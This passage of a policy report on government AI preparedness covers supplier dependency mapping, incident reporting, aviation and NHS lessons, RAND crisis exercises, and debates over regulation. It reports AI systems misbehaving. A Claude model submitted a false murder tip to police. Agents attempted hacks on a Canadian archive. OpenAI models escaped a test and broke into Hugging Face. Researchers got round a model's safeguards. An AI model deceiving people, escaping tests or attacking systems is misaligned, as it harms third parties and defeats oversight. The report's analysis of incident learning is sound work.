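A dependency map also has to be updated when court rulings affect a supplier's status. The US government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August, a federal judge struck down one designation (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude. In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

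The case may continue. A bipartisan group of former officials asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling threatened all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the federal government, had a deal that gave civilian agencies Claude for $1 per user. In September, while the Pentagon was removing the model, Anthropic extended that offer to 31 October, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). Price is a poor guide to dependence, because a $1 product would appear near the bottom of a spending report even if thousands of officials couldn't do their jobs without it.

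A government that stops using Claude may still depend on it through its contractors. Government lawyers told a court that one of the supply chain risk designations of Anthropic would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. If the contractor then lost access to Claude, the software already written would keep running, but repairs and updates might take longer. A dependency map should therefore list the tools needed to maintain a product separately from those needed to run it.

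### When nobody can say what a model did

Officials can know that a system contains a model without knowing which decisions the model affected. During the war on Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

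Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

A developer generally can't see what a customer does on a classified network, so a government can't rely on the developer to reconstruct events. The department using the model has to keep its own record of which model version produced which output and who acted on it. The dependency map only needs to note where this record is and who may read it. The record would also help if the department switched suppliers, because engineers could see which tasks the replacement has to perform.

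### Who could use Mythos

Access to the most capable models can depend on parties outside the contract. After Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, the White House reportedly stalled the company's plan to give more firms access. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that officials cited limited computing power as one important reason. A developer may therefore be unable to supply a paying customer, even if it wants to, when there aren't enough chips to run the model for everyone.

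In early June the White House launched a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide, and it lifted the ban at the end of the month.

A British hospital could not have prevented this, even with a watertight contract, because a foreign government made the decision. A dependency map should therefore list, for every frontier model, the developer, the governments that can restrict it, and whoever allocates its computing power.

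The harm from a ban of a few weeks would depend on how a department uses the model. A team that scans old code for flaws could wait or use a slightly weaker model, since many models near the frontier did this about equally well in the British pilots. But if a team relied on Mythos to spot intruders on a live network, it would need a replacement the same day.

### Registers that already exist

Financial regulators have the most developed system of dependency mapping. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services. For services that support its critical functions, the firm must also record important subcontractors, where data is stored, how hard the provider would be to replace, and whether the firm has an exit plan and has identified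 alternatives.

The firms send these registers to their supervisors, who combine them to find the providers that many firms share. In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities named 19 critical providers and put them under direct oversight. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it, although banks may use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud providers that are.

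Britain started with the providers. Since January 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators can then make the company map its supply chain, test its resilience and report incidents. The Treasury had still not designated any company by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained about the delay and said it wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of the year.

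Public AI inventories cover government departments but have a different purpose. They exist mainly so that citizens can see where officials use AI.

| System | What it records | What it misses | Are AI developers designated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU financial register | Contracts, subcontractors, location, difficulty of replacement | Services outside finance; models buried deep in other products | Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, as of November 2025 |
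| UK critical third parties | Supply chains of designated companies | Everything until the Treasury designates someone | None as of January 2026 |
| US federal AI inventory | Each agency's uses of AI and their purpose | Defence and intelligence; replacement times | Not applicable |
| UK algorithmic transparency records | A tool's purpose, supplier, workings and human oversight | Many internal tools; shared clouds; replacement times | Not applicable |

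The American inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, but the Pentagon was exempt, so its reliance on Claude would not have appeared. The British records contain more detail about each tool, but departments had published only 33 records by January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. Régis and colleagues also praise Canada for requiring a public register of government AI systems, their data sources and their known limitations. That register would be more useful to citizens challenging a decision than to a minister trying to replace a supplier.

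A government could adapt the EU's financial register for its own departments, since the register already records how difficult each provider would be to replace. The government would need to add the model version and require suppliers to report when they change the model, because otherwise an entry could be out of date within weeks.

### Is mapping a no-regret investment?

Mapping costs little compared with the services it covers. Suppose a government has 200 critical services and each takes ten days of staff time to map, at £500 a day. The first map would cost £1 million, and updating it might cost £300,000 a year.

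A dependency map would be useful even if AI became no more capable. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and emergency services. In 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre disabled 647 government systems and cut people off from essential services for weeks, as Régis and colleagues recount. Officials with a good map would at least have known quickly which services to restore first. The map has a good chance of passing the IPCC's strict test if somebody keeps it up to date and uses it.

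Winter and Bullock's argument for gathering information before choosing a policy applies to dependency mapping. The map may show that a department could replace a supplier in a week and so needs no expensive backup.

### Second suppliers and portable contracts

Michael responded to dependence by signing up several AI companies on the same terms. This works for the Pentagon, but a second supplier is worth having only for some services.

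Suppose a department can keep a backup supplier ready for £1.5 million a year, which would cut the time needed to replace its current supplier from 120 days to ten. If each lost day costs the public £500,000, the backup would save £55 million in a failure, so it is worth buying if the chance of losing the current supplier is above about 2.7 per cent a year. If each lost day costs only £10,000, the backup would save £1.1 million, which is less than it costs to keep for a year, so the department should accept the risk.

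A second supplier helps only if the problem that stops the first doesn't stop it too. Two suppliers that run on the same cloud give no protection against an outage of that cloud. Suppliers may also object to the same uses of their AI. According to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced a backlash.

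A department can make a later switch cheaper by writing portability into its contracts. It would own its data, instructions, test cases and logs, receive them in a usable format, and get several months' notice before a model is withdrawn. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud providers to help customers leave, and from January 2027 it bans them from charging for this. The department would still have to rebuild the workflows around its data, which was much of the work at the Pentagon. To stay fully portable, it would also have to avoid features that work with only one model, and these may be the most useful ones.

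Small countries may lack the bargaining power to get such terms. Régis and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI together, as they did with vaccines, to obtain audit rights and data portability that none of them could demand alone. But if they all choose the same supplier, a failure there could disrupt every government at once. A joint contract with at least two suppliers would avoid this, though it would somewhat weaken the governments' bargaining power.

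### Open-weight models and domestic computing

If a government keeps its own copy of an open-weight model, no developer or foreign government can withdraw it. The government would still have to maintain and secure the copy and have enough computing power to run it. AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested was several months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. Such a model is good enough for sorting letters, but not for defending a network against the newest attacks.

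A model's origin can also be a problem. GLM-5.2 comes from a Chinese company. Running it on an isolated government machine stops it from sending data abroad, but testers might miss a hidden flaw in the model. A department could reduce this risk by using the model only as a fallback for work that staff check.

Domestic data centres would give a government priority access to computing power in a shortage. The Centre for Future Generations says Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and wants a high-security European data centre because building one takes years. Such a centre would still run on imported chips. It could also become a new point of failure, as the South Korean government's data centre did. Régis and colleagues warn that self-sufficiency creates this danger, and recommend a mix of public infrastructure and private suppliers. A modest amount of domestic computing,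 spread across more than one site, is a reasonable low-regret investment. A very large amount would be worthwhile only if demand were high or foreign suppliers became unreliable.

Building a national frontier model is much riskier. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if that continued. A country that spent $1 billion in the first year and kept pace for two more would spend about $9.2 billion (1 + 2.4 + 5.76) on training alone. More efficient methods could lower this cost, but they would also help the country's competitors.

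If AI progress stalled, free open-weight models would soon do most of what a national model could. If progress sped up, the country would have to keep spending or fall behind. Building a national model makes most sense for a country that seriously expects to lose access to everyone else's models, so the case for it, unlike the case for mapping dependencies, rests on a forecast.

### Could the map help an attacker?

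A hostile state that obtained a complete dependency map could see which single company to attack if it wanted to stop pension payments, tax collection and hospital appointments together. Attackers can already piece together part of this information from contract notices, job advertisements and public AI registers, and AI makes that easier. They would find it harder to learn which fallbacks don't work or how long it would take to replace a supplier.

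A government can publish what each AI system is for and who supplies it, and keep the connections, weaknesses and replacement times secret. Each department would see its own entries, and only a small central team would see them all. The map doesn't need passwords, network addresses or security settings, which would help an attacker much more than a planner.

Whether the map is worth its cost depends partly on keeping it secret. Suppose it would save £20 million in a major failure, and such a failure has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year. The average benefit is then £2 million a year, and upkeep costs £300,000 a year. If a leak would cause £50 million of extra damage, the map is worth keeping as long as the annual chance of a leak is below 3.4 per cent. If the map does leak, the government may be worse off than if it had never drawn one, so a badly guarded map isn't a no-regret investment.

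Too much secrecy would also make the dependency map useless, because the people who restore services in a crisis must be able to read it without waiting for clearance or approval. They need a recent copy on paper or on an offline computer, because an attack that shuts down the government's systems could make the online version unavailable too.

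## How can governments learn from AI incidents, near misses and exercises?

A government learns from an AI incident when somebody finds out why it happened, recommends a change, and later checks whether the change worked. The laws in California, New York and the EU mostly deal with an earlier step, getting companies to report incidents. None of these governments yet has an independent body that investigates AI failures the way accident boards investigate plane crashes.

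Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count an event as an incident if it caused harm or if it could have but didn't, which is a near miss. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant recommends ten times the right dose of a drug. This is a near miss if the pharmacist notices and a harm event if the patient takes that dose. The assistant's fault is the same either way, so the hospital could learn as much from the near miss without anyone getting hurt.

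### Six steps from an incident to a fix

| Step | What has to happen | Why AI makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices that something went wrong | An AI agent's actions can look like spam or ordinary web traffic |
| Report | They tell a body that can act | The victim may not know that AI was involved |
| Triage | Officials pick out the reports that matter | A harmless event can reveal a dangerous ability |
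| Investigation | Somebody establishes the cause | The developer holds the records and may have changed the model |
| Recommendation | The investigators say who should change what | The fault may lie in the model, its instructions, its tools or the customer's security |
| Check | Somebody confirms that the change works | A fix for one model may fail in the next |

Detection alone can take months. *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, published by the Associated Press (Ortutay, 2026), includes an incident on 18 July involving Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The form was marked as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October, 83 days later.

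In this incident, a model gave the police false information unprompted, and a more convincing tip could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person. Yet officials who ranked reports by the harm done would put it last. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, but outsiders cannot check whether that worked.

Investigators cannot always tell whose model was responsible for an incident. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that AI agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. It told the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt. The agents' tactics resembled earlier activity that Transluce had traced to OpenAI, but it did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and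 had briefed Canadian officials.

Investigators who know which model was involved may still struggle to reproduce what it did, because a model can respond differently to the same instructions each time. If a fault appears once in 1,000 runs, investigators who repeat the task 100 times have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance, all with the original version of the model, the same instructions and the same tools. If the developer has retired that version or deleted the records, investigators may never find the cause.

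AI investigators have an advantage over aircraft crash investigators because a developer can store an exact copy of a model and run it again. Requiring companies to keep the model and its records after a serious incident would cost them little, and most of an investigation would depend on that evidence.

### What companies have to report

The table compares the main reporting duties. The EU has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines.

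| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | What the public sees | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Since January 2026 |
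| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a new office in the financial regulator | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A yearly report from the office | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide the systems, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious damage to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No routine publication | In practice from December 2027 |
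| EU code for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed the code, to the AI Office | Similar harms, plus serious cyber breaches such as theft of a model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No routine publication | Legal duty since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

The Illinois law that takes effect in January also covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, companies can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

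No company's report under any of these rules appears to be public. California accepts reports from the public and developers through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but it hasn't published any. The yearly summaries will help the state spot trends, but may not help developers avoid repeating each other's mistakes, because a total such as "four loss-of-control incidents" leaves out how each one happened.

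The reports themselves may not contain much either. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text of the law on Counsel Stack also requires the report to say whether the company was using the model internally. The required items don't include the cause. That is reasonable for a report due within 15 days, when the company may not know the cause yet, but the state needs a second, fuller report later. The EU's code calls for a final report within 60 days of the company resolving the incident.

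### The hack that nobody had to report

California's AI safety law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. State officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's reporting categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The break-in injured nobody and fell well short of the threshold, but it showed that a model could escape from a test and attack another company.

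In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on 18 September. The order refers to AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months, and asks officials for advice on requiring companies to report a range of loss-of-control incidents.

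In November, officials recommended wider incident reporting, tested plans for shutting down a model, and a state power to order a shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Legislators would still have to turn these proposals into law.

A duty to report every escape from a testing environment would be a good start, because a company can usually tell whether one has happened. A duty to report all "concerning behaviour" would be much vaguer, so cautious companies would send the government many trivial reports while others would send none. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that how to sort incident information is one of the choices California has to get right early, and that the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious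 incidents.

California also subpoenaed OpenAI over the cybersecurity risks of its agents (Abdullahi, 2026, *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks*). In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company, blaming the hack on its lack of safeguards (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence and can compensate victims. But it can take years, and companies that expect to be sued have a reason to record as little as possible about what went wrong.

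### How aviation learns

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines.

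The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. Crimes and accidents don't qualify.

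A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can't fine anyone or write regulations, and courts can't use its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. It brings in the manufacturer and the airline to help establish the facts, but draws its own conclusions. The Department of Transportation must reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days, and the board keeps a public record of whether anything changed.

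In aviation, reports also come from many kinds of people. According to Wei and Heim, the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, technicians, air traffic controllers and others. One study they cite estimated that 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. Air traffic staff supplied only 7 per cent of those reports, but they added details to another 7 per cent that someone else had also submitted.

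Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, partly because of reporting and partly because engines, navigation and training improved. Nobody can say how many crashes the reports prevented. The Dulles accident is still strong evidence for sharing near misses, because the warning existed six weeks earlier and never reached the TWA crew.

### Why hospitals learned less

Hospitals copied aviation's reporting systems but got much weaker results. England's National Health Service (NHS) opened a national system in 2003 that eventually collected more than two million reports a year. In *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016), the safety researcher Carl Macrae argued that health services had put too much effort into collecting reports and too little into investigating them.

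If reviewers spent 15 minutes on each of two million reports a year, the work would take 500,000 hours, or about 300 full-time staff. That would cover only reading the reports, without interviewing anyone or testing a solution. Many reports also concern familiar problems such as patient falls, where the ten-thousandth report adds little to the first hundred.

Hospitals also mostly investigated their own incidents. A ward might retrain a nurse who had picked up the wrong drug, when the real problem was that two drugs came in nearly identical packaging. Only a national body could raise that with the manufacturer. England created one in 2017, 14 years after it began collecting incident reports, and modelled it partly on air accident investigators.

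Hospital incident reports are still worth collecting. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff identified most new incidents, but patients, families and risk managers found some that staff had not reported. Hospitals' main mistakes were in how they handled the reports they received.

### What carries over to AI

| Feature | Aviation | NHS in its first decade of national reporting | Frontier AI now |
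|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for people who report | Confidentiality and waived penalties | Confidentiality, but staff often feared blame | Whistleblower laws in some states |
| Who receives near misses | NASA, which can't punish anyone | A national safety agency | Mostly the company itself |
| Who investigates serious cases | An independent board | Usually the hospital itself | The company, sometimes with outside help |
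| What happens to recommendations | The government must reply in public | Often left to each hospital | No general system |

Governments could copy the independent investigator almost directly. An AI investigator would need a legal right to a company's records and to a stored copy of the model, plus a few engineers who can use them. Because only a handful of companies build frontier models, a small team could investigate every serious incident in depth. Britain's AISI could lend the investigator specialists but shouldn't run it, because AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models and may have tested the model that failed.

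Aviation's waived penalties carry over less well to AI. A pilot who hides a dangerous mistake might die if it happens again, but an AI company that hides one may lose little because the harm often falls on others. An engineer who reports a near miss in good faith should have protection. The company should have much less, and none if it concealed the incident.

Wei and Heim found few systems meant both for learning from incidents and for holding people responsible for them, because the two aims usually require opposite designs. A confidential channel attracts frank reports but lets some wrongdoing go unpunished. They suggest a government with both aims may need separate systems. California could keep its mandatory reports and lawsuits and add a voluntary channel for near misses, run by a body that can't sue.

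A pilot usually knows when something nearly went wrong, but evidence of an incident involving an AI agent may be scattered among several parties. The victim may see only a strange login, the cloud provider a burst of traffic, and the developer an odd line in a log. Wei and Heim point to pesticide injury reporting as a closer model than aviation. Farm workers, doctors, poison centres, laboratories and several government agencies all report these injuries, because no single group sees enough of them.

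Volunteers run public databases of AI incidents, but these rely heavily on news stories and often lack the details needed to explain a failure. Eight of the nine industries Wei and Heim studied have other reporting systems.

### Britain's plan for AI incidents

Ministers may add near-miss reporting to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as part of a wider plan, announced on 12 October 2026, to learn quickly from AI incidents. The Cabinet Office also said that the NCSC and AISI were working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

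The plan leaves open which companies would report, what would count as a near miss, and who would investigate. One drawback of using the bill is that it mainly covers essential services and the digital companies that support them. A power company would know that an AI agent had tripped its alarms, but perhaps only the developer, which may be in California, would know why.

Even before any law passes, ministers could ask every department to report AI near misses to one team, beginning with the AI systems the government uses itself. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November would make a good first subject for an independent investigation with a published summary, provided that the police and intelligence agencies agreed on what to leave out.

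### Exercises as rehearsed incidents

Some incidents would be too harmful to wait for, so governments rehearse them. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put officials and researchers through an imaginary AI crisis. By October 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play, according to Rich Girven's account for RAND. The number of simulations is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page.

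Each session lasts two hours, and players need no preparation. Ten to 16 people usually act as the US president's senior national security advisers. They recommend a response to a crisis, then learn how the situation has changed, usually for the worse, and recommend another. Note-takers record what the players argue about and what they wish the government had.

| Scenario | Runs | The crisis | What players wanted |
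|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion project to build AGI in a year, and an American company says it already has AGI | Ways to check the company's claim, and faster decisions |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents | Ways to trace the attack, backup systems and a response plan |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic | Better biological surveillance and early warning |

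Smith and colleagues' report on the Robot Insurgency exercise gives the most detail. In the first turn, players didn't know who had launched the attack. They wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan, if China was responsible, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if an AI agent was acting alone. Wrongly blaming China could have turned a technical failure into a war.

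Players also wanted to stop infected robots, vehicles and control systems without turning everything off, but found that the government had little ability to do so. Nobody had a list of vulnerable systems or an arrangement with the companies that ran them. Players asked for a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, communications that would still work if the agents had taken over telephone networks, and a private channel to Beijing set up before the crisis.

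Some responses made sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and drones. Smith and colleagues call these no-regret responses, but only in the sense that they suited any culprit. The players did not have to show that the measures would be worth their cost if the attack never came.

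The ten runs of the biological scenario had 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players gave surveillance and early warning the highest priority. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Better surveillance would also help against natural outbreaks.

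### What the games can't show

A government can't use a game to estimate how likely a crisis is, and RAND doesn't claim that it can. Nor can it use a game to show that a capability would work. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to counterattack the rogue agents, with ideas ranging from isolating a data centre to setting off an electromagnetic pulse, but the exercise didn't test whether any of them would succeed.

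An exercise's scenario also shapes the participants' answers. RAND withheld the attacker's identity, so unsurprisingly every group asked for a better way to identify attackers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. A different definition in the briefing might have produced different advice.

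Of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The players were therefore not representative of the people who would handle a real crisis. They could still notice missing plans, but how they behaved is weak evidence of how a cabinet would behave with lives at stake.

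Real events have since supported one of the findings, the players' request for faster attribution. In 2026 Transluce could not say with confidence whose agents had tried to hack the Canadian archive.

An exercise is most useful if the government treats its results like an investigator's recommendations. Someone should be responsible for closing each gap by a deadline, and a later exercise should test whether it has closed. RAND planned a similar test, in which players would face the same scenario as earlier groups but with the capabilities those groups had lacked. If those players did no better, the government would learn that those capabilities were the wrong investment before buying them.

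### Prevention gets most of the attention

Companies and governments have done much more to prevent AI disasters than to prepare for them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on testing models and deciding when to release them. They contain much less about what companies, governments and infrastructure operators would do together if a dangerous model got out anyway. For example, the policies don't cover a model that copies itself to outside computers but can't improve itself, so that nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

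Even very good prevention eventually fails. If safeguards stop 99 per cent of serious threats, and the threats are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 threats gets through is 63 per cent. Mengesha still considers prevention the better investment against the worst outcomes, and argues only that some of any new funding should go to preparedness.

Preparedness gets less investment because everybody benefits from it while a few organisations pay. A cloud provider that practises cutting off a rogue AI agent protects thousands of other companies, which contribute nothing to the cost. Mengesha reviewed company policies and research on other industries but did not measure spending, so the evidence can't show how large the investment gap is. The lack of a standing investigator and the vagueness of Britain's plan suggest that the gap exists.

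Mengesha proposes a register in which companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each record what they would do in various imagined emergencies. A public authority would compare the answers and might find, for example, that a hospital planned to move its records to a backup cloud that the provider planned to shut down in the same emergency. Each plan looks sensible alone, so without the comparison the hospital would discover the conflict during the crisis.

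The full proposal also includes financial bonds that a company would lose if it didn't act as promised. These could backfire, because a company might protect its money by filing a vague plan, or by following a bad plan when it should have improvised. An attacker could also use the register to see how everyone intended to respond, so it would need the same protection as a dependency map.

A government could begin by asking a dozen organisations to file plans for three or four scenarios, with no penalties. It could then bring them together for an afternoon, give them one of the scenarios, and see how many followed the plans they had filed.

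## What are the objections to building state capacity first?

Some critics of building state capacity first say it will lead to heavy regulation. Others say it delays overdue regulation. None of the objections gives governments a good reason to stay unprepared, but some show that capacity is not enough by itself. The most damaging objection is that a government can understand a danger well and still have no means of stopping it.

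Winter and Bullock answer four objections to their strategy: regulators may misuse new tools, flexible rules may bypass democracy, governments may abuse their power, and private bodies could do the work. They also argue against people who want strict limits now. They say much less about other uses of scarce experts, false assurance, or how quickly unused capacity decays.

### Will regulators use their tools too early?

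Adam Thierer, a researcher at the free-market R Street Institute, defends "permissionless innovation". Under this principle, people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses (R Street Institute, *The high price of regulating AI*). Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" approach with America's "try-first" one, which he credited with making the country the leader in almost every part of computing. Complicated rules also hurt small firms most, because large ones can afford the lawyers.

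On this view, a new AI regulator is dangerous even if it starts with modest duties, because an office that exists to find AI risks has a reason to find some in order to justify its budget.

Winter and Bullock accept much of the history behind this argument. They think barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by prolonging air pollution. They also cite a 1992 US law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. But they consider it short-sighted to prevent overregulation by deliberately weakening regulators. They would rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and they argue that reporting duties and more testers give officials little power to abuse.

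The US government had little capacity when it banned Mythos in June 2026, yet the ban was more drastic than the regulation Thierer had feared. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes how it came about, at a time when CAISI had roughly 30 staff. Amazon's researchers reportedly found a way round the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. Within about a day, the Commerce Department had required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to any foreigner. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting them down for everyone, and the public waited 18 days to get Fable 5 back.

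In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Chilson and Thierer (2026) called this worse than licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines. They asked Congress for clear standards and transparent procedures under civilian control. A government that can't judge a danger may therefore overreact to it. But more experts might not have helped, because officials apparently paid little attention to CAISI's tests of the models.

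The dispute is more about powers than expertise. Thierer told Congress that it could give CAISI more authority and funding to oversee frontier models, and the libertarian Cato Institute agrees that good AI policy needs technical experts inside government. Hiring experts into government also hasn't clearly led to early regulation so far. Britain founded AISI in 2023 and still hasn't given it powers over developers, while the EU passed its AI Act first and then struggled to hire. Two cases can't settle the question, and Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, warns that voluntary arrangements can turn into binding ones. Thierer's worry is therefore a good reason to define new powers narrowly, but it does little to justify leaving testing teams understaffed.

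### Is waiting also a bet?

People who want a halt or strict licensing think that the danger grows while a government only watches. By the time its experts are sure, a company may have built a system that nobody can control, or so many businesses may depend on the technology that no politician dares to restrict it. Delaying limits therefore works only if a clear warning comes first and ministers act on it in time, and if either doesn't happen, the government may not get another chance.

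This view has gained support. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

Winter and Bullock reply that an international ban on frontier AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so even its supporters should back capacity in the meantime. That still looks right for a worldwide ban, but binding national limits have become more plausible since they wrote in April. In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By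 December, Congress had three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
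| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. At the pace METR measured between March 2024 and February 2026, the length of the software tasks that models can complete would grow nearly sixtyfold in those 18 months.

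Part of any such delay is unavoidable, because limits need people to enforce them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI to test models before release. Developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would restrain them only when CAISI could finish testing on time.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) found a similar view among European AI experts surveyed in mid-2024. When asked what would keep the EU's AI rules effective as technology changed, 84 per cent rated enforcement resources as important, a higher share than for any other factor. But 80 per cent also opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation. Only about 20 people answered these questions, and only one worked in industry.

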